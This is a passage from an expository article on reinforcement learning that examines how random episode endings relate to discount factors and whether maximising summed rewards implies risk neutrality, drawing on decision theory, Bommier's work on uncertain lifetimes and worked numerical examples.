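# Reinforcement learning when episodes end at random: risk neutrality and its alternatives

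## How a random ending becomes a discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn high numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. Each run of the agent is called an episode, and many episodes end unpredictably, as when an engine fails, a user walks away, or an operator switches the robot off. The standard mathematics represents these endings with a discount factor, a number that makes rewards count for less the later they come. This substitution is exact if the goal is only to maximize the average total reward. It is easy to misread, though, because a discounted sum and the total reward from a randomly ending episode can have the same average but differ in most other respects.

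### Values and gambles

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) defines it by five parts: a planning horizon (how long decisions go on), a set of states s, the actions a available in each state, the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving to a next state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action at every step.

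Following a policy produces a random sequence of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, with steps counted from zero. The undiscounted sum of the rewards that arrive before the session ends is the total return, X. The value of a state, v_π(s), is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Computing it by listing every possible session would be hopeless, and the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, avoids the listing by tying each state's value to the values of its successors:

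v_π(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v_π(s′) ]

Here E is the average over the policy's choices and the random moves that follow them. The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the next state, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually called the discount factor.

The average outcome determines the choice only for a risk-neutral agent. Decision theory describes other attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Puterman and Chan compare a certain $100 with an even chance of $0 or $200, which has the same average. An agent with u(r) = √r prefers the certain $100, and one with u(r) = r² prefers the gamble.

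The certainty equivalent measures such preferences as the sure amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. Under the square-root utility, the gamble has an average utility of about 7.07, the same as the utility of a sure $50, so its certainty equivalent is $50. Under the squared utility, it is about $141. For a risk-neutral agent, it is exactly $100, the gamble's average, so the agent is indifferent between the two offers. Risk neutrality always applies to a particular quantity, since a person may be risk-neutral about dollars and risk-averse about hours of delay. Puterman and Chan consider only risk-neutral decision makers in their book and remark that most of the literature on Markov decision processes does the same.

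### From survival odds to weights

Suppose that step 0 always takes place, and that after each step the session continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1−γ, the hazard. The hazard does not depend on what the agent does or how long the session has lasted. The session must continue t times to reach step t, so step 1 takes place with probability γ, step 2 with probability γ², and step t with probability γᵗ.

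To derive the discounted sum, we can treat the process as running forever under policy π, with a separate series of coin tosses determining when the session ends. Let Iₜ equal 1 if the session is still going at step t and 0 if it has ended. The total return is X = I₀R₀ + I₁R₁ + I₂R₂ + …, and we can derive its average in four stages.

1. E[X] = E[I₀R₀] + E[I₁R₁] + E[I₂R₂] + …, by linearity of expectation: the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.
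2. E[IₜRₜ] = E[Iₜ] × E[Rₜ] for every t, because the coin tosses are independent of the agent's states, actions and rewards.
3. E[Iₜ] = γᵗ, because the average of a quantity that is either 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1.
4. So E[X] = E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + … = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], by linearity of expectation again.

The expression inside the last bracket is the discounted return, the sum of rewards over an endless session with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. So the expected total return of the randomly ending session equals the expected discounted return of the endless one. Because there are infinitely many terms, the first and last steps of the derivation require the sums to converge. Bounded rewards are enough to guarantee this, because if no reward exceeds M in size, neither expected return can exceed M/(1−γ) in size.

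The equality holds for every policy, so both objectives rank policies identically, and a programmer who optimises one also optimises the other.

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, however strongly the terms depend on one another. This linearity does not hold in general for medians, the average of a square root, or the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, so replacing the average with any of these stops the derivation at its first step. The second step assumes that termination is independent of states and actions, which can be false in some environments. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where this assumption fails.

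The Bellman equation gives the same result more directly. After each step, the agent continues to a state worth v_π(s′) with probability γ, or enters a terminal state with probability 1−γ and earns nothing from then on. Its expected future return is γ v_π(s′) + (1−γ) × 0, and the second term drops out. The zero in that term is the terminal value, the value the model assigns to being stopped. This choice is harmless here because the session is sure to end eventually and the agent cannot affect when, so any other constant would change every policy's expected total by the same amount.

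The derivation also works when the odds of ending change from step to step. Cruz-Suárez, Ilhuicatzi-Roldán and Montes-de-Oca (2013), in *Markov Decision Processes on Borel Spaces with Total Cost and Random Horizon*, allow any distribution of session lengths that is independent of the process. They average over the possible lengths and then swap the order of the two sums, which makes the weight on step t the probability that the session reaches step t. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) applies the same identity to learning algorithms and requires the weights to have a finite sum. That sum is the mean session length, so the mean must be finite.

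With a constant hazard, the agent can ignore how much time has passed. A session that has lasted thirty steps has the same prospects of continuing as one that has just begun, so a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. This can fail with other distributions of the ending time. In a counterexample from Iida and Mori's *Markov Decision Processes with Random Horizon* (1996), the hazard changes once, after the first stage, and no fixed rule from states to actions is optimal.

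They also work through an inventory problem in which a firm stocks an item whose sales life ends at random. The best initial order grows with the mean lifetime and shrinks as the lifetime becomes more variable. The firm in the model maximises expected reward, so the smaller order does not come from risk aversion. In their examples, a more variable lifetime with the same mean makes an early end more likely, and that alone reduces the order.

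### Other reasons to discount

The idea of a random ending is about as old as the field. It appears in Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953, in which two players' moves jointly determine the next state. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* describe his condition that play has a positive chance of stopping in every state, for every pair of moves. David Blackwell, writing on Markov decision processes in 1962, instead used the discount factor γ to value future income, so that a unit of income n days in the future was worth γⁿ today.

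Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes* states the equivalence as a proposition, and later authors usually cite it from there. The result is older, and Iida and Mori credit it to Ross. In *Death and Discounting* (2001), Shwartz argued that the discount factor models a random lifetime of the process. He added that a mixture of several discount factors generally represents a process about which the controller has only partial information, rather than several time scales.

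A γ in a training objective may represent at least two facts about the world, though often it represents neither. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish random termination, a property of the environment that an engineer could check against a record of session lengths, from time preference, a property of whoever wants the reward. Time preference can arise because money loses value to inflation, or because some people prefer a reward now to the same reward later. It should have its own symbol, δ. When both apply, the reward at step t has weight (γδ)ᵗ, and the expected value depends only on the product γδ. A combined factor of 0.9 could mean a 10% chance of termination at each step and no time preference, no termination and δ = 0.9, or about 0.95 for each factor, and the objective alone can't distinguish these cases.

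The remaining reason is numerical convenience, which Dewanto and Gallagher call artificial discounting because γ is then part of the algorithm, not the problem. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, and a γ below 1 makes it finite if the rewards are bounded. It also allows the Bellman equation to be solved by applying its right-hand side repeatedly, starting from any guess at the values. Each application is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Discounting can also reduce the noise in estimates of how a change to the policy would change its value, but it introduces some bias.

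Sources differ on how seriously to take the convenience argument. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the finite return and the contraction as mathematical advantages of discounting. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the appeal to finite sums unsatisfactory because it doesn't explain what the factor means, and favors interpreting γ as a coarse model of a process's lifetime.

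The paper considers industrial equipment that a controller samples once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting twenty years, or about 175,000 hours. Under that reading, γ would have to be roughly 0.999998. A γ of 0.99 would mean that the equipment lasts a hundred hours on average, so an engineer who uses 0.99 is more likely to have chosen it for convenience than as an estimate of the equipment's lifespan.

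### One agent, two returns

A small example shows what the equivalence leaves open. An agent with no choices to make earns 1 per step. It always completes the first step, and after each step the episode continues with probability 0.9. Its total return is the number of steps, N, which equals n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

One session in ten ends after a single step. Slightly more than half end within seven steps, so the median is 7. The mean is higher, at 1/(1−0.9) = 10, because a minority of sessions run long. About 12% go beyond twenty steps, and about one in a hundred goes beyond forty-three. The variance is 0.9/0.1² = 90, so the standard deviation is about 9.5, nearly as large as the mean. The Bellman equation v = 1 + 0.9v gives the same mean, since its solution is v = 10.

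The discounted return, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, is a geometric series. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, the discounted sum of a constant reward has this form and can be written in closed form. For a reward of 1, the sum is 1/(1−γ), which is again 10. Here the session never ends and the rewards are fixed, so no coin toss affects the return, which is always exactly 10.

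| | Total return | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 9.5 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 10 |
| Chance of exactly 1 | 10% | 0 |
| Chance of more than 20 | about 12% | 0 |

The discounted return is calculated for a session that never ends, so a trainer who lets sessions stop at random and also multiplies the reward at step t by 0.9ᵗ counts the ending twice, unless the second factor represents something else, such as time preference. Using both lowers the average return to 1/(1−0.81), or about 5.3.

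The same two readings of γ apply when the agent works towards a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an agent with γ = 0.99 that reaches a reward of 1 in fifteen steps, so its discounted reward is 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. If γ is a time preference, the agent is sure to get the reward but values it at 0.86, whereas if γ is a survival probability, the agent has an 86% chance of getting the full reward and otherwise gets nothing.

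The two returns have the same mean but different distributions, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. An agent that dislikes a one-step session more than it likes a nineteen-step session would prefer one to the other. It cannot act on that preference if its objective is built on the discounted return, because the discounted return has already averaged over the possible session lengths.

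## Whether adding up rewards assumes risk neutrality

An agent that maximises its expected total return is risk-neutral about total return by definition, because it ranks gambles only by their average total. Critics who say that reinforcement learning assumes risk neutrality often mean more than this, perhaps that the agent is indifferent to how unpredictable the length of its session is, or to risk in whatever the rewards stand for, such as money or finished tasks. Either claim can be false even if the agent is risk-neutral about total return.

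### Total return, session length and the underlying good

Suppose an agent that earns 1 per step can choose between a session of exactly ten steps and a coin toss between one step and nineteen. Both options give a total reward of 10 on average, so the agent is indifferent. It is risk-neutral about session length because its total return is proportional to the number of steps.

That proportionality holds only if every step is worth the same. If the reward starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% at each step, ten steps earn about 6.5. One step earns 1 and nineteen earn about 8.6, so the coin toss averages 4.8. The agent now prefers the ten-step session, although its attitude to total return has not changed. A time discount δ of 0.9 on constant rewards would have the same effect. Growing rewards make the agent prefer the coin toss. If the first step earns 1, the second 2 and so on, ten steps earn 55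 and the coin toss averages 95.5.

Whether the agent is risk-neutral about the underlying good depends on how the designer converted that good into reward. Suppose the reward for a step is the square root of the number of tasks finished in it. Finishing four tasks for certain earns 2, while an even chance of finishing none or nine earns 1.5 on average. The agent chooses the certain four even though the gamble finishes 4.5 on average, so it is risk-averse about tasks within a step.

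This aversion does not carry over to the session as a whole. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, uses a test that Richard proposed in 1975, which we can apply to the task-finishing agent. The session has two steps, each either good (nine tasks, reward 3) or poor (one task, reward 1). In the first lottery, the agent gets one good step and one poor step, and a coin toss decides the order. In the second, the coin toss decides whether both steps are good or both are poor. The agent always finishes ten tasks in the first lottery, and finishes eighteen or two in the second. Its total reward is always 4 in the first and either 6 or 2 in the second, which also averages 4, so the agent is indifferent between them.

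Someone who prefers the mixed lottery has what Bommier calls temporal risk aversion. A sum of rewards that each depend only on their own step cannot express this preference, however sharply the reward for each step curves. Temporal risk aversion applies to the risk of a session ending early, because an early end takes away all the later steps together.

### Bommier's argument about length of life

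Economists met the same problem when they modelled people who don't know how long they will live. The standard model, which Menahem Yaari published in 1965, adds up the utility u of consumption c at each age t. It weights each term by s(t), the probability of being alive at that age, and by α(t), a time preference:

Σ s(t) α(t) u(cₜ)

This has the same form as the discounted sum in reinforcement learning, with utility in place of reward and s(t) in place of γᵗ. *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier, 2006) showed that treating survival this way makes the strong assumption that people are risk neutral about length of life.

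Suppose a person has no time preference and every year of their life is equally good, with utility v. A life of T years then has utility vT, so expected utility is v × E[T]. Life expectancy is therefore the only feature of the distribution of T that matters to this person, who is indifferent to a wider spread of possible lengths if the mean stays the same.

As with the shrinking rewards above, a time preference makes later years count for less, so utility is no longer proportional to T. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (Bommier and Villeneuve, 2008) therefore states the result for consumption paths that change over time just enough to offset the time preference. On those paths, additive utility is equivalent to risk neutrality about length of life.

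They say the neutrality arises because, in the additive model, an extra year adds the same utility however good or bad life has been so far. This is like assuming that an extra dollar is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. They credit John Broome with making the point first. In 1993 he called neutrality over discounted quality-adjusted life years, which health economists use to measure the benefits of treatment, "surely implausible".

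Bommier's alternative keeps expected utility but removes time preference. He applies an increasing function φ to the whole undiscounted sum, so that the utility of a life is φ(Σ u(cₜ)). A linear φ gives back the additive model without time preference, and a concave φ makes the person risk-averse about length of life. (Epstein–Zin preferences, another departure from additive utility, work recursively and belong with the recursive objectives discussed later.)

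A person with a concave φ discounts the future even without any time preference. The worst outcome for such a person is a life that is both short and poor. Since nobody can rule out a short life, the person avoids that combination by consuming more in the early years. Bommier proves that when φ is concave and each year has positive utility, the discount rate exceeds the hazard rate of death and rises as φ becomes more concave.

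For example, suppose φ(x) = (1 − e⁻ᵏˣ)/k, the hazard rate is a constant μ, and utility is the same u every year. His formula for the discount rate then simplifies to μ + ku, compared with μ for the additive model without time preference. In the 2006 article, he found that constant risk aversion about length of life leads to approximately exponential discounting, while hyperbolic risk aversion leads to approximately hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and flattens later.

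Impatient behaviour could therefore come from a preference for having things sooner or from risk aversion combined with the chance of dying. Bommier shows that these explanations are hard to tell apart, because under any single pattern of mortality, versions of his model can come arbitrarily close to an additive model with non-negative time preference. The two models make different predictions only when mortality changes.

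Some indirect evidence favours the non-additive model. Bommier and Villeneuve compared both models with estimates of how the value of avoiding a risk of death changes with age. These estimates were based on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. The additive model could not fit the estimates, but a model with an exponential φ fitted them well. Bommier and Villeneuve acknowledge that economists disagree about how this value changes with age, so the better fit may partly reflect the choice of data.

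Bommier's argument applies to any agent, human or not, that maximises an expected sum of rewards and values each step equally. The resulting risk neutrality about session length is not necessarily a defect, because a designer may have good reason to want it even if people are rarely risk neutral about the length of their own lives.

### A survey about longer and shorter lives

Delprat, Leroux and Michaud (2013) tested the assumption in *Evidence on Individual Preferences for Longevity Risk*. In February 2012 they surveyed 1,425 people aged 40 to 60 from the RAND American Life Panel, an internet panel with broad coverage of the US population. Respondents could choose to live to exactly 80, choose an even chance of living to 70 or to 90, or say they were indifferent. They had to imagine that their health and standard of living would stay the same however long they lived, so that every year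 would be about equally good. Another question used a wider gamble of 65 or 95.

| Gamble offered against living to 80 | Chose 80 for certain | Chose the gamble | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or 90 | 38.2% | 35.4% | 26.5% |
| 65 or 95 | 59.2% | 19.1% | 21.7% |

Roughly 75% of respondents were therefore not risk neutral, but many of them liked the risk. With the narrower gamble, nearly as many respondents liked the risk as disliked it.

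To measure how strong these preferences were, Delprat and colleagues changed the certain age one year at a time until the respondent switched. Among respondents who switched, the average coefficient of risk aversion was 0.009, which is close to zero but statistically distinguishable from it. By their formula, a person with this coefficient would give up about half a year of the certain life to avoid the narrower gamble, and about a year to avoid the wider one. Risk neutrality describes most individuals in the survey poorly, but it describes their average much better, because risk aversion and risk seeking partly cancel.

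The answers also varied considerably between questions. The share choosing the gamble fell by about 16 percentage points when the gamble had a wider spread of outcomes, and the correlation between a respondent's two coefficients was about 0.5. Attitudes may really depend on the size of the risk, or some respondents may have answered unreliably. A few said they found the questions hard to think about, since people hardly ever decide when they die.

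Time preference could also have affected the results, despite the instruction to treat the years alike. Delprat and colleagues point out that impatience alone would lead everyone to choose the certain option, so it cannot explain why a third of respondents took the first gamble. It may explain some of the choices that look risk-averse.

The journal version, *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk* (2015), concludes that there is little empirical support for using expected utility and additive lifetime utility together. The survey cannot show which assumption is wrong, because a respondent who is not neutral towards longevity risk might maximise the expected value of a non-additive utility, or might not maximise expected utility at all.

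### The axioms behind additive reward

Theorists have separated the two assumptions by working out which preferences an expected sum of rewards can represent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* to examine Richard Sutton's conjecture that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. In their framework, an outcome is a history, a finite record of what the agent observed and did at each step. A lottery assigns probabilities to histories, and the agent's goal is a ranking of lotteries.

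They begin with four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
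- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on histories such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms don't restrict u, which could be the total return, its square root, or a function that depends on the order of events. An agent that maximizes expected utility can therefore have any attitude to risk in total return.

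Sums come from a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let x be a single step, and write x·A for the lottery in which x happens first and A follows. The axiom requires that each step x has a factor m(x), between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B the agent is indifferent between

- x·A with probability 1/(1+m(x)), and B otherwise; and
- x·B with probability 1/(1+m(x)), and A otherwise.

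If we write out the expected utilities and rearrange them, this becomes

u(x·A) − u(x·B) = m(x) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting x in front of both lotteries therefore multiplies the difference between them by m(x), whatever the lotteries are. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when u has the form

u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x) u(h)

for every history h, where the empty history has utility zero and the reward r(x) depends only on the step x.

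They write γ for the factor, but it is not a continuation probability here, because a history describes a session that has already ended. The chance of ending affects only how likely each history is. For total return, m(x) is 1 at every step, and a constant value below 1 would be a time discount δ.

Two histories are enough to show what the fifth axiom adds to the other four. Suppose one history has nine steps and the other has one, with a reward of 1 per step. A coin toss decides which of them happens, and the agent may add one step at the start of either. Adding it to the long history gives a session of ten steps or one, while adding it to the short history gives nine steps or two. With m(x) = 1, the fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two choices, which both average 5.5 steps.

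An agent whose utility is the square root of its total return prefers to add the step to the short history. An even chance of ten steps or one gives an expected utility of (3.16 + 1)/2, or about 2.08, while an even chance of nine or two gives (3 + 1.41)/2, or about 2.21. The agent maximises expected utility and satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so only the fifth axiom rules out its preference. Critics of additive reward therefore don't have to reject expected utility.

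The fifth axiom does not imply risk neutrality if the factor m(x) can vary with the reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, make this clearer by using two axioms of different strength. One of them, memorylessness, requires that the ranking of two possible futures from the same state never depends on what happened before. Together with the four standard axioms, it implies that each step has a reward r(x) and a positive multiplier m(x) on everything that follows. Exponential utility has this form, although it is risk-averse about total return.

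Their stronger axiom, additivity, forces the multiplier to be 1. It requires that swapping one past for another not change the agent's ranking, even when the future is only one branch of a larger lottery. They derive the result from a coin toss, much like the one above, between a session with more steps and an empty one. An agent that satisfies additivity can plan each part of a session separately and ignore the parts it cannot change.

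An agent that can ignore its past is much easier to train, but this does not require additive reward. Memorylessness restricts preferences less than additivity does, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that it is enough for some optimal policy to depend only on the current state, provided that the values of policies exist.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula from a different starting point. His agent ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, instead of finished histories. He adds three axioms to the expected-utility ones. The agent must ignore differences between policies that could never affect what happens, its plans must agree with its later preferences, and the distant future must eventually stop mattering. Together, the axioms imply a version of the Bellman equation in which the factor on future value depends on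 the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

He illustrates the need for a variable discount factor with an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. The agent can jump down to a lower path but can't climb up. The low path has utility 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. His utilities for these paths and the routes between them satisfy his axioms, but no three-state Markov decision process with a fixed discount factor reproduces them. With a fixed factor of 0.9, the process that fits the optimal policy ranks two of the paths in the wrong order.

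More recent work has questioned where the independence axiom should apply. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives reward and a variable discount from expected utility and dynamic consistency, but applies the standard rationality axioms only to randomness in the environment. This allows entropy bonuses, which reward an agent for varying its actions, without contradicting expected utility.

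### Whether reward can encode any utility

Defenders of the reward framework can fairly reply that a designer who dislikes the risk attitude that comes from adding up rewards can choose different rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that the four standard axioms already make Sutton's conjecture trivially true if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for step x after history h is then the amount by which the step raises utility, u(h·x) − u(h), where h·x is h followed by x.

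To make the reply precise, let U be a utility function of total return, and let Gₜ be the undiscounted reward collected before step t, so that G₀ = 0 and Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + Rₜ. The session continues from each step to the next with constant probability γ, independently of what the agent does.

1. If the session lasts N steps, its total return X is G_N. Then U(X) equals U(0) plus the increments U(Gₜ₊₁) − U(Gₜ) for t = 0 to N−1, because every intermediate value of U appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and so cancels.
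2. From here the derivation is the one that gave the discounted sum, with the utility increments of an endless session in place of its rewards. The increment at step t counts only if the session gets that far, which has probability γᵗ whatever the agent has earned, so

E[U(X)] = U(0) + Σ γᵗ E[U(Gₜ₊₁) − U(Gₜ)]

The sum again converges if the increments are bounded. If U(x) = x, each increment is Rₜ and the formula reduces to the ordinary expected discounted return. If the agent can influence when the session ends, the first stage still holds, but the weights are no longer simply γᵗ.

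Adding up rewards therefore does not assume risk neutrality about total return, session length or money. If each reward is the change in utility at that step, the sum, with the usual discounting for the chance of ending, can represent any expected utility of total return for which it converges. The agent is risk-neutral about the sum of these changes, but only in the sense that every agent that maximises expected utility is risk-neutral about utility.

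The designer must apply U to the running total, though, not to each reward separately. Every reward in the running example is 1, and its square root is also 1, so taking the square root of each reward changes nothing and leaves the agent neutral about session length. With the square root of the total, the first step adds 1, the second about 0.41, and the tenth about 0.16. The weighted sum of all the increments is about 2.86, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of about 8.2 steps, compared with 10 for the risk-neutral agent.

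The drawback is that the same step now earns different rewards depending on what came before, and this can change the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent with square-root utility reaches a final choice between a guaranteed 3 and an even chance of 0 or 8. If it has collected nothing so far, the guaranteed 3 has a utility of 1.73 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.41. If it has already collected 100, the gamble is slightly better, at 10.20 against 10.15. No reward that depends only on the current state and action can make the agent choose correctly in both cases, unless the state includes the amount collected.

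How serious this is depends on how much of the history affects the utility. Bowling and colleagues warn that for an arbitrary utility function, calculating the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent may not have. If utility depends only on the total return, the agent needs to remember just one extra number, the running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland, Borsa and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of adding this number to the state to a 2011 method by Bäuerle and Ott. A later section explains how the algorithms use it.

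The reply covers only preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what it first received gives a total of 1 every time, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance.

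They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and suggest adding information to the state. That lets the agent carry out the better policy, but a variance penalty also conflicts with independence. The variance of a mixture is generally not the average of the variances. This objective is not the average of any function U of total return, so there are no utility increments to use as rewards. The same is true of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst x% of outcomes.

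Pitis offers another way to encode preferences in reward, which does not require the agent to remember its past. For any preferences that satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, he constructs rewards for a standard decision process with a fixed discount factor, in which the same policy is optimal and has the correct value. The construction uses the optimal policy's utility, so the designer would already have to know that utility. The rewards can also rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, and an agent that is still learning may never find the optimal one.

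### Exponential utility in the running example

Exponential utility avoids most of the cost of remembering the past. With risk-aversion coefficient β, it is

U(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β

and its certainty equivalent is the entropic risk, −(1/β) log E[e^(−βX)]. Each utility increment splits into two factors:

U(Gₜ₊₁) − U(Gₜ) = e^(−βGₜ) × U(Rₜ)

The past enters only through e^(−βGₜ), which multiplies the value of every possible future by the same positive number. This factor cannot change which future is best, so the agent doesn't need to track its running total. In a related observation about length of life, Bommier and Villeneuve note that if φ is applied to a sum without time preference, a person's preferences stay the same at every age only when φ is linear or exponential.

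In the running example, Rₜ is always 1, so Gₜ = t. With β = 0.1, the first step is worth U(1) ≈ 0.952, and each later step is worth e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times as much as the one before. The table compares these values with those from the other utility functions, before weighting each step by the probability that the session reaches it.

| Step t | Chance of reaching it | Increment, risk-neutral | Increment, square root | Increment, exponential (β = 0.1) |
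|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.861 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 1 | 0.213 | 0.577 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.350 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.129 |

The chance of reaching a step also falls by a constant ratio, 0.9, so the two ratios combine into one:

E[U(X)] = 0.952 × (1 + 0.814 + 0.814² + …) ≈ 5.13

The effective discount factor has fallen from 0.9 to 0.9 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.814, although the agent has no time preference and the session is no more likely to end. This is the discrete version of Bommier's μ + ku. The hazard rate is about 0.105 and risk aversion adds 0.1, which gives a factor of e^(−0.205). The certainty equivalent is about 7.2, so the agent would accept a guaranteed 7.2 in place of a session that earns 10 on average.

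The figure of 0.814 depends on the reward being 1 at every step. In general, the Bellman equation for exponential utility is

V(s) = E[ U(r) + γ e^(−βr) V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the expected utility of what the agent earns from state s onwards. The factor on future value depends on the reward, so a step that earns 5 has an effective discount factor of about 0.55. Doubling every reward in the running example would lower the factor from 0.814 to about 0.737, whereas a time discount would stay the same.

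For this reason, a trainer cannot reproduce the risk aversion just by setting the discount factor to 0.814. Suppose the agent can skip the session and take a guaranteed reward of 6 instead. An agent that adds up ordinary rewards with a discount factor of 0.814 values the session at 1/(1−0.814), or about 5.4, and takes the 6. The agent with exponential utility values the session at 7.2 and turns the offer down.

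## Why discounting and random ending differ for a risk-averse agent

The agent that valued a session at 7.2 in the previous section applied exponential utility to its total return. Researchers often apply a risk measure to the discounted return instead, which values the same session at 10 with the same β. This objective still accounts for risk in the rewards, but not for the risk that the session ends early.

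### Two values for one session

In the running example, the discounted return is certain to be 10, so its entropic value is −(1/β) log e^(−10β), which is 10 for every β. Other risk measures also value a sure amount at exactly that amount. This is true of every member of the broad family that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) study in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, which includes entropic risk and CVaR.

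The total return is the number of steps N, which equals n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. Its certainty equivalent follows from this distribution.

1. The average of e^(−βN) is the sum of 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × e^(−βn) over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. This is a geometric series with first term 0.1e^(−β) and ratio 0.9e^(−β), so it adds up to 0.1e^(−β) / (1 − 0.9e^(−β)).
3. At β = 0.1, that is 0.0905/0.1856, or about 0.487.
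4. The certainty equivalent is −10 × log 0.487, or about 7.19.

The certainty equivalent falls as β rises, from 9.58 at β = 0.01 to 4.03 at β = 0.5 and 2.90 at β = 1. For very large β it approaches 1, the worst possible total.

For small β, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz approximate the entropic value by the mean minus β/2 times the variance. The total return has a variance of 90, so the approximation gives 9.55 at β = 0.01, which is close to the exact value. At β = 0.1 it gives 5.5, which is much too low because most of the variance comes from a few very long sessions, and these don't harm an agent that is earning reward.

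### Choices that change

Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 8 at the first step and nothing afterwards, or earn 1 per step until the session ends. The first step always happens, so the 8 is certain.

| Agent | Value of the 8 | Value of the stream | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 8 | 10 | stream |
| Averse to risk in discounted return (β = 0.1) | 8 | 10 | stream |
| Averse to risk in total return (β = 0.1) | 8 | 7.19 | the 8 |

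An agent averse to risk in its discounted return takes the stream however large β is, but one averse to risk in its total return switches to the 8 once β passes about 0.061. A milder aversion may not be enough to cause the switch. For example, the agent with square-root utility valued the stream at 8.2, so it would still take it.

Risk aversion can even have opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes an agent that starts in the corner of an 8-by-8 grid and can only move up or right. Six cells on the diagonal end the session, each with its own payoff, and the agent must choose which one to head for. The fourth cell pays 20 for certain, and each of the other five pays one of two amounts with equal probability.

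Moghimi and colleagues calculate the first two columns of values below with a discount factor of 0.8. The last two columns instead treat 0.8 as the probability that the session continues at each step, so an agent whose session ends before it reaches the reward gets nothing.

| Target | Payoff | Step of payoff | Mean | Discounted return, β = 1.5 | Chance of a zero total | Total return, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
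| 1 | 40 or 0 | 1 | 16.0 | 0.46 | 60% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 3 | 17.9 | 0.46 | 74% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 5 | 8.2 | 3.74 | 67% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 20 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.19 | 79% | 0.16 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 9 | 6.0 | 3.15 | 87% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 11 | 3.0 | 2.88 | 91% | 0.06 |

A risk-neutral agent heads for the second target whether it discounts or its session may end at random. With β = 1.5, the agent that discounts heads for the fourth target, which gives a sure 20. The agent whose session may end heads for the nearest target, although that one gives nothing half the time. At this level of risk aversion, its choice depends almost entirely on avoiding a total of zero, and every extra step makes zero more likely. The same mechanism makes people with uncertain lifetimes impatient in Bommier's model.

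The discounted return can still be the right quantity when sessions never end and the factor is a time preference δ, because there is no risk of an early end to leave out. The error comes from using the discount factor to represent termination and then applying a risk measure to the discounted return.

### A one-state example with costs

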